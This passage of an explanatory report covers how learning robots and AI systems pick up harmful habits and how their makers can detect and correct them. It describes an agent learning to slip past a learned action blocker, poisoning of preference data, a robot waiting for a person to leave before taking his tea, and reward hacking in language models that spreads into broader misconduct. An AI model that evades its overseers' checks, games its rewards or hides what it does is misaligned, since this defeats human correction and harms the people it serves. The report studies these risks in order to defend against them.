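The figure was low because an untrained agent makes many mistakes. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this reliably, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and many ledges to fall from, they estimated at least a year.

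Good pre-training makes a robot's dangerous actions rarer, so a blocker takes more human time to train by this method. Human judging also slows the robot down. If the cup robot chooses 20 movements a second and a person needs 0.8 seconds to judge each one, the robot has to run at a sixteenth of its normal speed. The makers could have people judge whole manoeuvres instead, such as reaching past somebody, or stage dangerous situations with dummies to gather examples faster. Saunders and colleagues similarly suggest using an agent that seeks out catastrophes in simulation.

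They also chose only catastrophes that an overseer could avert at the last moment. A person can stop a robot arm before it hits someone, but would find it much harder to foresee that a cup left on the stairs will trip somebody in an hour.

People training physical robots now often take over the controls when a robot is about to fail, and the makers of π*0.6 used corrections of this kind. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two ways for a robot to learn from these interventions. HIL-SERL stores the person's corrective movements with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward whenever a person steps in, so it can learn even from clumsy corrections. A robot trained with RLIF should also become more timid under a nervous supervisor, who steps in sooner.

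To reduce human labour, *UniIntervene++* gives most of the supervisor's work to a second learning agent, which decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person can still take over as a last resort. But the second agent learns alongside the robot, so it has early experience of its own. The *Road Runner* result is also a reason to check whether the robot can learn to get past the second agent.

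### Deciding whose feedback counts

Blocking a robot's actions doesn't control what people teach it, and even a small amount of bad teaching can do damage. Wu and colleagues, in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2025), studied systems that learn what to aim for from people's choices between two options. They reversed a small share of those choices to promote or demote a chosen outcome. In the most extreme case, the attack succeeded every time with only 0.3 per cent of the data altered. Existing defences gave limited protection. Their data came from simulated control tasks, recommendations and text, and they did not test physical robots in homes.

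Feedback can also conflict when everyone is honest. Suppose a mother likes the table cleared at once and gives the robot +1 for each mug it takes, while a father likes to finish his tea and gives it −1. If she is there seven evenings in ten and he is there the other three, the average is +0.4, and the robot learns to take the father's tea. A filter that discards unusual ratings as probable sabotage would make this worse, because it would discard the father's ratings. The makers would do better to record who gave each rating and whose mug it was about.

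A robot that learns first from trusted teachers can form sound habits before strangers reach it. This may not be enough. According to Lee's apology, Microsoft tested Tay with groups of users before releasing it to the public, but friendly testers may never try what an attacker will. Good lessons about one subject, such as cups, also don't protect a robot when a malicious visitor gives its first lesson about another, such as the cat.

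Makers can limit how much any one person contributes. A robot in a museum might learn from 100 visitors, of whom 95 give it two lessons each and five are pranksters who give it 50 each. The pranksters supply 250 of the 440 lessons, or 57 per cent. If the robot weights people equally, the pranksters' share falls to 5 per cent. But if they recruit 100 friends, as the poster on 4chan tried to do, they hold 105 of 200 shares, a majority again.

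Delay is the most useful protection against recruits, because it gives people time to notice them. If Tay had only collected conversations during the day, Microsoft could have reviewed them before Tay learned from them. If Tay received about as many messages as it sent, and a reviewer spent five seconds on each, the review would have taken about 130 hours, or less than a month's work for one person. The delay would not have stopped "repeat after me", which needed no learning, so Microsoft would still have needed to check what Tay was about to post.

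Reading the lessons one by one may not be enough either, because a reviewer could approve every lesson and still miss their combined effect. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) warns that bad behaviour may result from thousands of small things a system has learned, and that it may be hard to tell where it learned them. The makers of the cup robot could therefore train a copy overnight and give the old and new versions the same trial tasks in the morning, which would have to include people still drinking their tea. They would then install the new version only if it passed.

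All of this also slows down useful lessons, as the Institute points out. A family that corrects the robot on Monday evening may see it repeat the mistake until Tuesday. Where waiting is unacceptable, the makers could rely on rules that no teacher can alter, an idea in the psychologist Bertram Malle's proposals for household robots. They can also have the robot obey people without necessarily learning from them. Any visitor, including a child, should be able to stop the robot immediately by shouting at it, even if the makers later decide that it should learn nothing from the shout.

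## Proposals to socialise a robot before it enters a home

Dautenhahn (2004), in *Robots We Like to Live With?!*, proposed that trainers should bring up a household robot in a laboratory before a family took it home. She was concerned more with how the robot behaved around people than with how well it did its tasks. She argued that no fixed set of social behaviours would suit every household, so a robot should learn the manners, routines and preferences of the people it lives with. But she thought it unlikely that a robot could learn all this efficiently from scratch. The paper reports no experiment testing the proposal.

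### The puppy as a model

Dautenhahn used dogs as her model, which can be dangerous but live peacefully in millions of homes. Drawing on a book by Raymond and Lorna Coppinger, she described a critical period in which a puppy learns social behaviour most easily. This period ends at about 16 weeks, and most of the brain's growth happens during it. Later training can modify a dog's behaviour, but in her account the basic patterns last for life.

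A livestock-guarding dog that spends its first 16 weeks among sheep will follow sheep, greet them and protect them from predators for the rest of its life. Foxhounds that meet farm animals during the critical period do not hunt them later.

The effect also depends on which behaviours have appeared by the end of the critical period. Border collies begin to chase during this period, so chasing becomes part of how they play. In guarding dogs, predatory behaviour appears only after the period has closed and does not become part of their social behaviour. A robot's makers could try something similar by letting it get used to people before they enabled fast arm movements. Physics World's *Build a bot* (2020) describes such a staged start for the iCub, which can move only its eyes at first and gains other movements as its restrictions are lifted. Whether a robot would then avoid grabbing when it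 interacts with people would depend on how it learns.

The evidence on dogs is less exact than "16 weeks" suggests. *Canine Socialisation* (2022), a systematic review, puts the main period at 3 to 12 weeks. It notes that researchers now call such periods "sensitive" instead of "critical" because the behaviour acquired in them can still change. In a 1959 study of guide dogs, about 90 per cent of the 40 puppies that went to homes at 12 weeks later passed their training. The 22 that left at 14 weeks did slightly worse, and the 18 that stayed in kennels longer did much worse.

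In a 1961 experiment, researchers gave puppies from an isolated field one week of human company at different ages. The puppies that had their week at nine weeks old were the most attracted to people afterwards, but there were only three of them. One puppy that had no such contact before 14 weeks improved only slightly after three months of daily attention. According to the review, isolation experiments cannot separate the benefit of human contact from the trauma of isolation, and the robot in the box raised a similar problem.

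In *Social Behavior of Dogs*, a veterinary reference revised in 2025, Borns-Weil writes that the timing of a puppy's sensitive period varies with genes and surroundings. She calls the months after 12 weeks a "use or lose it" time, when young dogs still need new experiences. The dog model therefore supports teaching a robot during an early, more sensitive period and continuing afterwards, and gives less support to the idea that habits become permanent at a fixed age. Borns-Weil also rejects the idea that a dominance hierarchy describes how dogs relate to one another or to people, whereas Dautenhahn wrote that a puppy learns its place in the family hierarchy.

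### Three phases from user studies to the home

Dautenhahn divided a robot's upbringing into three phases:

1. Background studies. Researchers find out how a robot's behaviour and appearance affect people's attitudes, and what tasks, surroundings and personalities it is likely to meet. Dautenhahn expected this work never to be complete.
2. Socialisation in the laboratory. Trainers use these findings to form the robot's default behaviour. Different training produces different "breeds", and later experience modifies the defaults without replacing them.
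3. Personalisation in the home. A family chooses a breed. The robot learns to recognise the family's members and their relationships, and it goes on adjusting its defaults as the household changes.

For the cup robot, the first phase might show that people often leave a mug half full while they talk. In the second, trainers would drink tea slowly and object whenever the robot reached for a cup. In the third, the robot would learn how long the father in its home takes to finish his tea. The robot developed its habit of snatching tea because it encountered only abandoned cups in its first week, and the plan addresses that cause.

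Dautenhahn gave the second phase to trainers because she doubted that customers would spend as much time on a robot as on a puppy. In *Ethorobotics*, a later proposal that also takes the dog as its model, partnership depends on the time that both the person and the robot spend on social interaction. If that is right, a family would still need to spend time interacting with a robot that trainers had prepared.

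Robots of one breed would also leave the laboratory with identical defaults, so a trainer's mistake would affect every home with a robot of that breed, whereas a dog breeder's mistake affects a few litters. However, the makers could correct the mistake in all those homes at once, which a dog breeder cannot do.

### Why a robot's window for learning should ever close

Dautenhahn conceded that a robot in a changing home needs to learn throughout its life. But she argued for confining some of that learning to a limited period, because people rely on others having stable personalities. Someone who knows a friend's personality can predict what the friend will do without working it out afresh at every meeting.

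A simple model shows what this stability costs. Let $h$ be the strength of a habit, from 0 to 1, and let $\ell$ be the strength that a lesson teaches. Each lesson changes the habit by

$$\Delta h=\alpha(\ell-h)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. After $n$ lessons of the same kind, a share $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the original gap remains. The table compares a robot that still learns quickly with one whose window has almost closed.

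| | Open window, $\alpha=0.05$ | Nearly closed, $\alpha=0.002$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons needed to close half the gap | 14 | 347 |
| Time needed at three lessons a day | 5 days | 116 days |
| Share of the gap closed by 20 lessons from a prankster | 64% | 4% |

The low learning rate that protects the robot from a prankster also means that the family needs almost four months to half-correct a bad habit. Makers could set separate rates, so that the robot quickly learns where the cups go but only slowly changes how close it comes to people.

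A robot's makers could also decide who may reopen its socialisation window. A puppy's window closes to everyone, but a robot's could close to family and visitors while staying open to its makers, who would test each new version before installing it. The robot would then behave predictably between updates. However, the family would depend on the makers for serious corrections, and an update could suddenly change a character they had learned to predict.

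Stability is only worth having if the laboratory got the robot's character right, because bad habits, such as taking people's tea, can be stable too. Trainers can't foresee every household, so being able to correct a robot later seems more valuable than giving it a permanent character, provided that not everyone can make corrections.

### Forbidding bad lessons or building in a few norms

Dautenhahn hoped that socialised robots would need no "artificially imposed rules" such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people. Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, wanted firmer limits. In a 2015 article about the film *Chappie*, in which a robot learns from criminals, he argued that robots free to learn anything from anyone may as easily become bullies as saints.

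He described two ways to limit learning. In "reactionary" robot learning, programmers write rules that prohibit a robot from learning anything socially undesirable. In "democratic" robot learning, which he considered more moderate, programmers build in a few basic norms, including preventing harm, politeness and respect. The community then teaches the robot the rest, including what counts as polite in a particular place and when one norm gives way to another, as when someone is rude to save a life.

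The first approach requires programmers to foresee every undesirable lesson. The cup robot seemed to be clearing the table when it took the tea, and a rule against learning to steal would probably not have stopped it from learning to clear tables.

The second approach depends on how the community teaches. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle distinguished two ways that children learn rules. The first is by noticing what people regularly do and how strongly others react when somebody does something else. The severity of the reaction shows whether a rule is strict or a matter of convenience. The second is by having people explain and demonstrate rules, which is necessary because children can't learn a rule by watching if they have never encountered the situation it covers.

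Malle thought that robots could follow both routes. Robots lack a child's years of home life, so he suggested showing them films and television, with people helping them categorise what they saw. This would be an unusual early experience, because characters in dramas break norms far more often than most families do.

Malle proposed that a robot whose teachers contradict each other should ask the wider community which teacher is legitimate. He reasoned that at least a majority of a community usually holds its norms. But he also warned that robots could learn a community's hostility towards outsiders, and called such conflict between groups perhaps the greatest threat from robots. Asking the majority would not help here, because the majority might share the hostility.

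### A custom that conflicts with a built-in norm

Suppose the cup robot also serves tea. In one family the youngest child, aged six, carries the first cup to every guest as a sign of respect. The parents ask the robot to fill a cup with hot tea and hand it to the child.

Under the first approach, the makers prohibit the robot from learning to give hot drinks to children, so it refuses however often the family demonstrates the custom. The parents probably pour the tea themselves, and the child is no safer. If the makers had not thought of this danger, the robot would learn to hand the child scalding tea.

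Under the second approach, the robot has a built-in norm against harm and learns from the family how to apply it. It might learn to half-fill the cup and let the tea cool, satisfying both the norm and the custom. But the family also teaches it how to rank norms, and everyone at the table may say that respect for guests comes first. If the robot accepts this, the built-in norm no longer protects anyone. If it asks the wider community instead, strangers may reject even the safe version of the custom because it is unfamiliar.

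How precisely the makers state the norm matters more than which approach they choose. They could forbid the robot to hand anyone under ten a drink hotter than, say, 50 degrees, and leave the rest of the custom to the family. This would combine Malle's second approach with one firm prohibition from the first. This combination works for harms that a sensor can detect, but no sensor measures disrespect, so the robot would still have to learn politeness from people.

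### Moral development without coded rules

Pitti (2018), in *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics*, argued that engineers should not code any ethical rules into a robot. He reasoned that a robot experiences every situation through its body, so it should learn good conduct as it learns to move, by acting, making errors and imitating people.

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, objected to rules such as Asimov's on practical grounds, because they work only if the robot understands them fully, reasons perfectly and perceives the situation accurately. The limit on hot drinks, for instance, would fail if the robot mistook the child for a short adult.

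They proposed instead that a robot should have seven abilities. It would have values based on its own bodily needs, develop through interaction and respond to social emotions. It would also learn by watching others, perceive who caused an event, learn the consequences of actions and infer other people's goals.

In their main example, a robot sees one person hit another, who cries out. It detects the distress from the voice, face or posture and works out who caused it. It then lowers the value it gives to hitting, just as if it had done the hitting itself. Their model represents an emotional state with four numbers, which combine into a single value:

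$$V=\text{hope}-\text{fear}+\text{relief}-\text{frustration}$$

The robot learns from the difference between the value of what happened and the value it expected. Suppose the cup robot expects a value of 0.6 when someone takes a mug. It then sees the mother take the father's mug. He protests, and the outcome has a value of −0.4. The difference is −1, so the robot lowers its estimate for taking mugs from people, even though it has not taken one itself. This partly answers Techdirt's objection that a robot learns an act is bad only after doing it.

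If the father had laughed, the estimate would have risen. Balkenius and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which young children who had watched someone attack a doll were more likely to attack it later. They also leave open whether a robot should value a person less or more after seeing that person being hit, since either can happen depending on the situation. A robot in a house where everyone mocks the lodger could therefore learn to treat the lodger badly.

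Balkenius and colleagues accept that a robot's morality will depend on "where it spends its formative years", but argue that the robot will still be moral in the sense that it acts consistently with its own judgements. By that standard, a robot that bullies people in line with its own judgements is also moral, though a family would not call it that. They also admit that their robot could hardly learn why it is wrong to fly a flag upside down, because this requires understanding what the flag symbolises.

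The model includes shame, defined as an expectation of social punishment. A program can calculate this expectation whether or not the robot feels anything.

Pitti proposes that the robot form hypotheses about its situation and revise them when its predictions fail. He expects this to make its decisions easier to trace and explain, but he concedes that the robot must be free to act and sometimes to fail. If it fails while handling hot tea, it could scald a child. Learning by observation would prevent this only if the robot had already seen someone else make the same mistake. This risk is a good reason to keep a few fixed limits to prevent the worst outcomes, at least while the robot is learning.

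In the summary of his book, Lee makes the bolder claim that "developmental robots will learn empathy", whereas designers build other robots to know people as objects. Physics World describes the iCub pointing, playing with toys and using objects to push buttons. These skills are signs of competence, as are most of the differences that Lones and colleagues found between robots raised in three environments.

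An internal model of itself might help a robot predict how people will react, but a robot can predict a reaction without caring about it. If the cup robot predicts that the father will protest, it could wait until he leaves the room and then take his tea.

### Acceptable conduct instead of ideal ethics

Malle proposed that a robot should learn the norms of its community. In 2018 Rolf, Crook and Steil went further in *From social interaction to ethical AI* and made social acceptance the goal. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford, Rolf argued that much of the debate concerns dilemmas on which people themselves cannot agree, a sign that researchers are asking the wrong questions. He also pointed out that if a machine changes after release, designers cannot vet it as they would an ordinary product. Such a machine would have to keep using people's reactions to learn what they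 accept.

In their roadmap, Rolf and colleagues call for rewards based on social feedback and for learning systems that go beyond plain reinforcement learning. They suggest using "needs" to connect rewards with higher-level goals, and propose experiments and robots that could be used in them.

The robot that carried one cup back and forth for applause might do so less if it had a need for approval that a little praise could satisfy. Further applause would then not reward it until the need returned. The robot would still have to learn that people want the cup in the dishwasher.

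Acceptability is also easier to measure than ethical perfection. A researcher can count how often people object when a robot takes a mug without first settling a moral dilemma. But the count depends on who is present and who speaks up, so a robot guided by acceptance alone would serve the people who react most openly. The people who attacked Tay would have approved of its worst remarks, and a guest who dislikes being interrupted may be too polite to say so.

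### What researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have taken a robot through Dautenhahn's three phases, and no project in 2025 or 2026 appears to have revived her plan. Nobody has tested the proposals of Malle, Pitti, Balkenius and colleagues, or Rolf and colleagues in full either, but researchers have tried out several parts of these proposals.

*What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) describes an experiment in which the humanoid robot Pepper learned what it could do in ten places of five kinds, including a library. At each new place, Pepper guessed what kind of place it was, and the experimenter gave the right answer. Pepper then asked three questions about whether particular actions were allowed there. It treated the first answer about a norm as certain and revised its certainty after later answers. It learned new norms without forgetting old ones, but because it chose its questions at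 random, it never asked whether it could watch people or things in the library. The researchers postponed having Pepper use the norms to choose its actions, so the experiment did not test how it behaved.

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns norms about other people's property from direct instructions or from examples. It can also infer who owns an object when somebody appears to protest about a broken rule. If the cup robot had this system and the father protested when it took a mug, it could infer that the mug was his. In simulated and real-world experiments, the system handled objects while following a variety of norms. This supports the idea that people can teach a robot local rules, but it does not show that early lessons have more effect than later ones.

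*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) describes a method that makers could use to turn stated norms automatically into rewards for a reinforcement learning agent. The paper applies the same norms in different domains, so makers would not need to design a new reward for every task. The norms guide what the agent learns, unlike a prohibition on certain lessons, which limits what it may learn.

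*NormGym* (2026) is the closest recent test of learning from a community, though it uses several interacting agents and no household robot. A newcomer enters an established community with a hidden norm and has 200 steps to pursue its own task while inferring the norm from what others do and what they publicly punish. All 50 norms are arbitrary, so the test can measure how well an agent fits in but provides little evidence about what it should do when a local custom is harmful.

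*Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes how researchers worked with families to design robot reminders for their routines, then studied the reminders in homes for four days. The study resembles Dautenhahn's first phase and the beginning of her third, without the laboratory upbringing in between. Four days is too short to show whether a robot's habits would last.

A direct test of her plan would need three groups of identical robots. Before the first group went into homes, trainers could teach it not to take tea from people. The second group could get the same lessons after a month in homes, and the third could get none. If, several months later, the first group still took fewer mugs than the second, the timing of the lessons would matter. If the two groups behaved alike, later training would work just as well.

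## Robots that improve from their own work: π*0.6

Dautenhahn's plan remains untested, but the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence has had robots practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and has measured what the practice changed. Its model π*0.6, announced in November 2025, was first trained on fixed data and then learned from its own attempts. This evidence comes from physical robots, but nearly all of it concerns how well they perform tasks.

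The model takes in camera images and a written command and produces movements. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π*0.6* (2025), explains that a robot trained only on demonstrations can easily learn to succeed half the time, but very rarely learns to succeed every time, because its small errors compound. Training it to also copy its own attempts would teach it to repeat its mistakes, so the developers needed to tell it which parts of an attempt had gone well.

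### How the robots practised

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe the method, which they call Recap:

1. The developers pre-train the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which cover many tasks and several kinds of robot.
2. They tune it on demonstrations of one job, such as making espresso.
3. The robot attempts the job many times. In some attempts an expert watches and takes over the controls when the robot makes a mistake. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
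4. The developers train a second network, the value function, on all the data for the job so far. It estimates from the camera images how much longer the job will take.
5. They use these estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected.
6. They train the policy on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, its program always requests a "better" action.

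They can then repeat steps 3 to 6 with the improved policy.

The reward behind the labels is simple. Each step costs 1, success costs nothing more, and failure costs a large extra amount. In a successful attempt, the value at any moment is therefore minus the number of steps left. The label depends on the action's advantage,

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

where $V(o_t)$ is the estimated value of what the robot observes at step $t$, and $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. During practice $N$ is 50, which is one second of movement for these robots.

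Suppose the value function estimates that the cup robot needs 400 more steps to load a mug. If the estimate is 330 a second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = +20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first estimate. If the estimate is still 400, the advantage is −50.

This calculation can trace a failure to an earlier mistake. In the company's example, an espresso robot struggles to insert the portafilter, the metal holder for the ground coffee, because the robot picked it up at the wrong angle. Once the value function has learned that such grasps lead to trouble, the estimate drops at the moment of the grasp, so the grasp gets the bad label.

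Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the practice data counted as "better". For T-shirts and shorts they lowered this share to about 10 per cent, because high-quality demonstrations had produced a policy that folded reliably but slowly. The slowness is a rare example of a mildly maladaptive habit that physical robots acquired from early experience and that the developers then had to train out.

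Every human correction automatically counts as "better". Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes experts always correct well, but they also say that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. A careless correction would therefore enter the training data as a good example.

Human corrections also make up for weak exploration. These robots did not deliberately try unpromising actions, and found new solutions only through randomness in the policy and human help. If the cup robot had stopped grasping mugs by the handle, it might never try again by itself, but a person could take over and lift one that way.

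Each round of training started from the pre-trained model instead of the latest version, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. Like the resets that helped the simulated quadruped, this method kept the data and discarded the recent weights. But it also kept the pre-training, so the new network did not have to learn to move from scratch.

### What the practice changed

Each job had a time limit, from 200 seconds for an espresso to 600 for a box. The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability.

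| Job | Practice attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Throughput rose by 50% |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled |
| Making a double espresso | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections and 360 with, in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |

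For varied laundry, the researchers trained on 11 kinds of item but measured results on button-up shirts, one of the hardest. Failures on laundry and espresso fell by about half. Final success rates were around 90 per cent or higher on every job except varied laundry.

The announcement makes a larger claim for espresso, that practice more than doubled both the success rate and the throughput. The paper's figures do not support the claim about the success rate, because if failures fell by about half, to under 10 per cent, the robot was already succeeding about 80 per cent of the time.

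One experiment tested whether practice could remove a particular bad habit. The researchers laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down, which they counted as a failure. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a physical robot can unlearn a habit it picked up in earlier training. But the test used a single garment in a fixed position, and the paper is inconsistent about how the robot learned. The main text reports 600 attempts in each round and no human corrections, while the appendix lists about 1,000 attempts without corrections and 658 with them. If the appendix is right, people helped to remove the habit.

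Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) presented the work at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. All the measurements come from the company's own tests.

### Labelling a bad experience or deleting it

Suppose the cup robot knocks over a mug, sets it upright neatly and then runs out of time, so the attempt fails. If the developers delete the attempt, the robot loses a good example of how to recover from a knock. If they keep it without labels, the robot also learns to copy the knock. Labels mark the knock as worse than expected and the recovery as better, so the robot can learn from both.

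Amin and colleagues compared their method with advantage-weighted regression, which discards much of the poor data or gives it less weight. Using the same T-shirt and shorts data, that method reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower robot. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping bad examples.

The company tested labels more directly with a successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), whose training data carry labels for speed, for quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and for whether the robot made a mistake. The researchers sorted human demonstrations of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained eight models. They trained four with labels, one each on the best 30 per cent, the best 50 per cent, the best 80 per cent and all of the data, and four on the same subsets without labels.

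Performance kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality data, as long as the data was labelled; without labels, the extra data could make the model worse. When the finished robot works, its program sets the labels to quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recorded range.

Labelling carries a risk that these experiments did not measure. The network still learns how to produce the bad behaviour, which could return if the program requested the wrong label or if a person had labelled the behaviour wrongly. For a clumsy grip, this risk is probably worth taking. If a vandal has taught the cup robot to hit people, deleting those examples seems safer, since that ability has no use in a household.

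### When one robot's work becomes another's early experience

Ai and colleagues also trained their model on recordings of π*0.6 practising. This single general model matched the earlier specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and had higher throughput than they did on boxes and varied laundry. A version trained without recordings of robots' own attempts did worse on all of these tasks.

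The experience one model gained at work became part of the next model's early experience. The labels can steer the new model away from only the faults that somebody noticed, so a habit the raters never marked down, such as reaching too close to people, could pass from the old model to the new one.

Ai and colleagues also studied how a robot may ignore a command if it has always done something else in that kind of scene. In their data, robots clearing tables always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, earlier models struggled and the new one did much better.

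The equivalent test for the cup robot would be to show it a table full of mugs and tell it to "leave these". After thousands of recorded table clearings, the robot might clear them anyway, and the family could reasonably object.

Such results are hard for outsiders to check. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) points to the lack of widely accepted benchmarks. The company presented loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as a new task, but The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues themselves say that the amount of data makes it difficult to establish which tasks are truly new. Establishing which bad examples the training data contained would be just as difficult.

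### Finishing the job at a bystander's expense

The reward in Recap depends on whether the job succeeded and how long it took, but not on whether the robot bothered anyone. Because every step reduces the total reward, the more annoying of two successful methods can score higher if it is faster.

Suppose the cup robot can reach across a seated person in 200 steps or go round in 300, and has done each equally often so far. The average is 250 steps, so over the whole movement, reaching across has an advantage of +50 and going round has −50. With a threshold of zero, the training labels the rude route "better" and the polite one "worse", so the next version of the robot will reach across people more often.

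If people marked every such reach as a failure, with an extra penalty of 1,000, the labels would swap. Reaching across would have a total penalty of 1,200 and the average would be 750, so going round would have an advantage of +450. The collar experiment suggests that robots can respond to a stricter definition of success, although the direction the collar faced didn't matter to anyone in that experiment.

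This example is an inference from the method, as Amin and colleagues did not measure effects on bystanders. But their raters judged each attempt on several qualities before combining the answers into one verdict, so developers could add a question about whether the robot disturbed anyone. A separate label, like π0.7's label for mistakes, would preserve more information, because a robot can do a task skilfully and still disturb someone.

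Someone would still have to notice the disturbance, and the robot's cameras may not show the face of the person it reached across. Families would need an easy way to report an incident, and the makers would need to match the report to the right moment in the recording.

### Where robots learn in 2026

The robot learns from its own experience between periods of work, not during them. Amin and colleagues collected a batch of attempts, retrained the model and then put it back to work. The robot that folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours did so with a policy that was no longer being trained.

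The company's commercial service also keeps training away from the robot. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published on 13 October, describes how customers can upload data and tune a model on computers the company manages. The customers' robots then use the tuned model through a connection to the company's servers.

In another company post, Physical Intelligence reports results from Weave, a partner whose robots fold laundry. Here, too, the learning happened in a central model. Adding Weave's data to that model's pre-training cut repeated missed grasps by 42 per cent and human interventions by 50 per cent.

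These documents cover one supplier and its partners, so they do not show how every household robot learns. Sony's robot dog, for instance, keeps adjusting its personality to its owner after sale. But the documents are consistent with the wider practice of freezing a robot's policy before delivery. For robot arms that handle a family's belongings, the best-documented way of learning in 2026 is through updates that a company trains centrally.

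### One lesson for a whole fleet

Central training, often called fleet learning when many robots contribute data, protects against bad luck. If handles work nine times in ten and 1,000 cup robots each try one, about 100 will fail. Each of those robots might give up on handles if it learned alone, but with pooled data every robot could learn that handles usually work.

It also lets people screen the data before training and test the new model before any family receives it. If the model turns out badly, the company can withdraw it everywhere.

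Pooling data from many robots does not remove an error they all share. If the reward ignores whether people are still drinking, a thousand homes will supply a thousand times as many examples in which taking someone's unfinished tea counts as a success. An update could also spread the habit to homes where the robot had behaved well. Physical Intelligence says it can update the models behind its service rapidly, which would speed up both the spread of a mistake and its correction.

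Robots in a fleet also differ, so behaviour that works for one can be harmful in another. *Physical AI* describes how learning can conceal hardware drift, the gradual change in a machine as it wears. Suppose the rubber on a cup robot's fingers wears smooth, and the robot compensates by squeezing harder. This works, so the training labels a hard squeeze "better". The oldest robots would have both the smoothest fingers and the most data, and training on that data could lead new robots to crush china. Developers could reduce this risk by recording each robot's condition with its data.

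### A release check for learned behaviour

When a company trains its robots centrally, a natural time to check for bad habits and stop them is just before it installs an update. There are precedents for parts of such a check in published work, but it is an inference that they would extend to how robots behave in homes.

The check would start with fixed test scenes. Amin and colleagues used set tasks with time limits and written standards for success, and the collar experiment deliberately began from an awkward position. For the cup robot, developers could add scenes with a person holding a half-full mug, a child reaching for the same cup as the robot, and a guest asleep beside a cup. They should keep these scenes out of the training data, as Ai and colleagues did with robot attempts at the tasks they used to test generalisation.

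The number of trials determines which faults the check is likely to find. The coverage formula for language models applies here, with faults in place of solved problems. Running 299 trials, which would take about five hours at a minute each, gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100 trials. But the same test has only a 3 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trials. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each collect 20 cups a day would produce that fault about twice a day.

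Developers should also run the previous version through the same scenes. In the box experiment, throughput fell after the first round of practice and rose only after the second, so a robot doesn't necessarily improve with every round. An average can also hide worse behaviour. Developers could refuse any update that takes tea from people more often than the old version did, even if it clears more cups.

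Limits on force and space would apply even if the policy had learned something harmful. Developers can start from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, which limits contact force and pressure for different parts of the body. A home with small children would probably need lower limits. The makers could also forbid the arm to enter the space around a person's face. A further inference is that these limits should sit in a separate controller that training cannot alter, unlike the learned blocker that the *Road Runner* agent got past. They would prevent some injuries, but not harmful behaviour that uses little force, such as taking someone's tea.

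The company could then install the update on a few robots before the rest. This would limit the harm from faults that the tests missed, though rare faults would still take time to appear. With ten cup robots, the once-in-10,000 fault would occur about every 50 days. Makers would therefore need to keep collecting complaints after the full release, which the law may require anyway.

Finally, the company needs to keep the old version ready to install, along with a record of the settings and hardware it worked with, so that it can withdraw a bad update from homes. This recommendation is an inference from the work of Amin and colleagues, who returned to a saved pre-trained model at the start of every round to avoid drift in training.

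Restoring the old model would leave the tea-snatching recordings in the company's dataset, still labelled "better". As with a reset, someone would have to relabel or delete them before the next round of training.

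## A language model whose learned cheating spread to other behaviour

Most of the bad habits described so far appear only in situations like the ones where they were learned. A cup robot that has learned to take people's tea might take their coffee too, but nothing in its reward would make it start hiding the mugs it breaks. However, in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reported that after they let a language model learn to cheat on programming tasks, it also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

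The cheating is a form of reward hacking, in which a learner gets a high reward without doing what its developers intended. Researchers call the spread emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct leads to misconduct in areas the training never covered. The evidence comes from language models and concerns misconduct rather than loss of ability.

### The same code after a different request

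Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect earlier with a simpler method. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* reports that the model gave such responses around 20 per cent of the time on a small set of harmless questions.

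Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the user's request to ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the answers were identical, the request must have changed what the models learned from them.

### Learning to cheat by reinforcement

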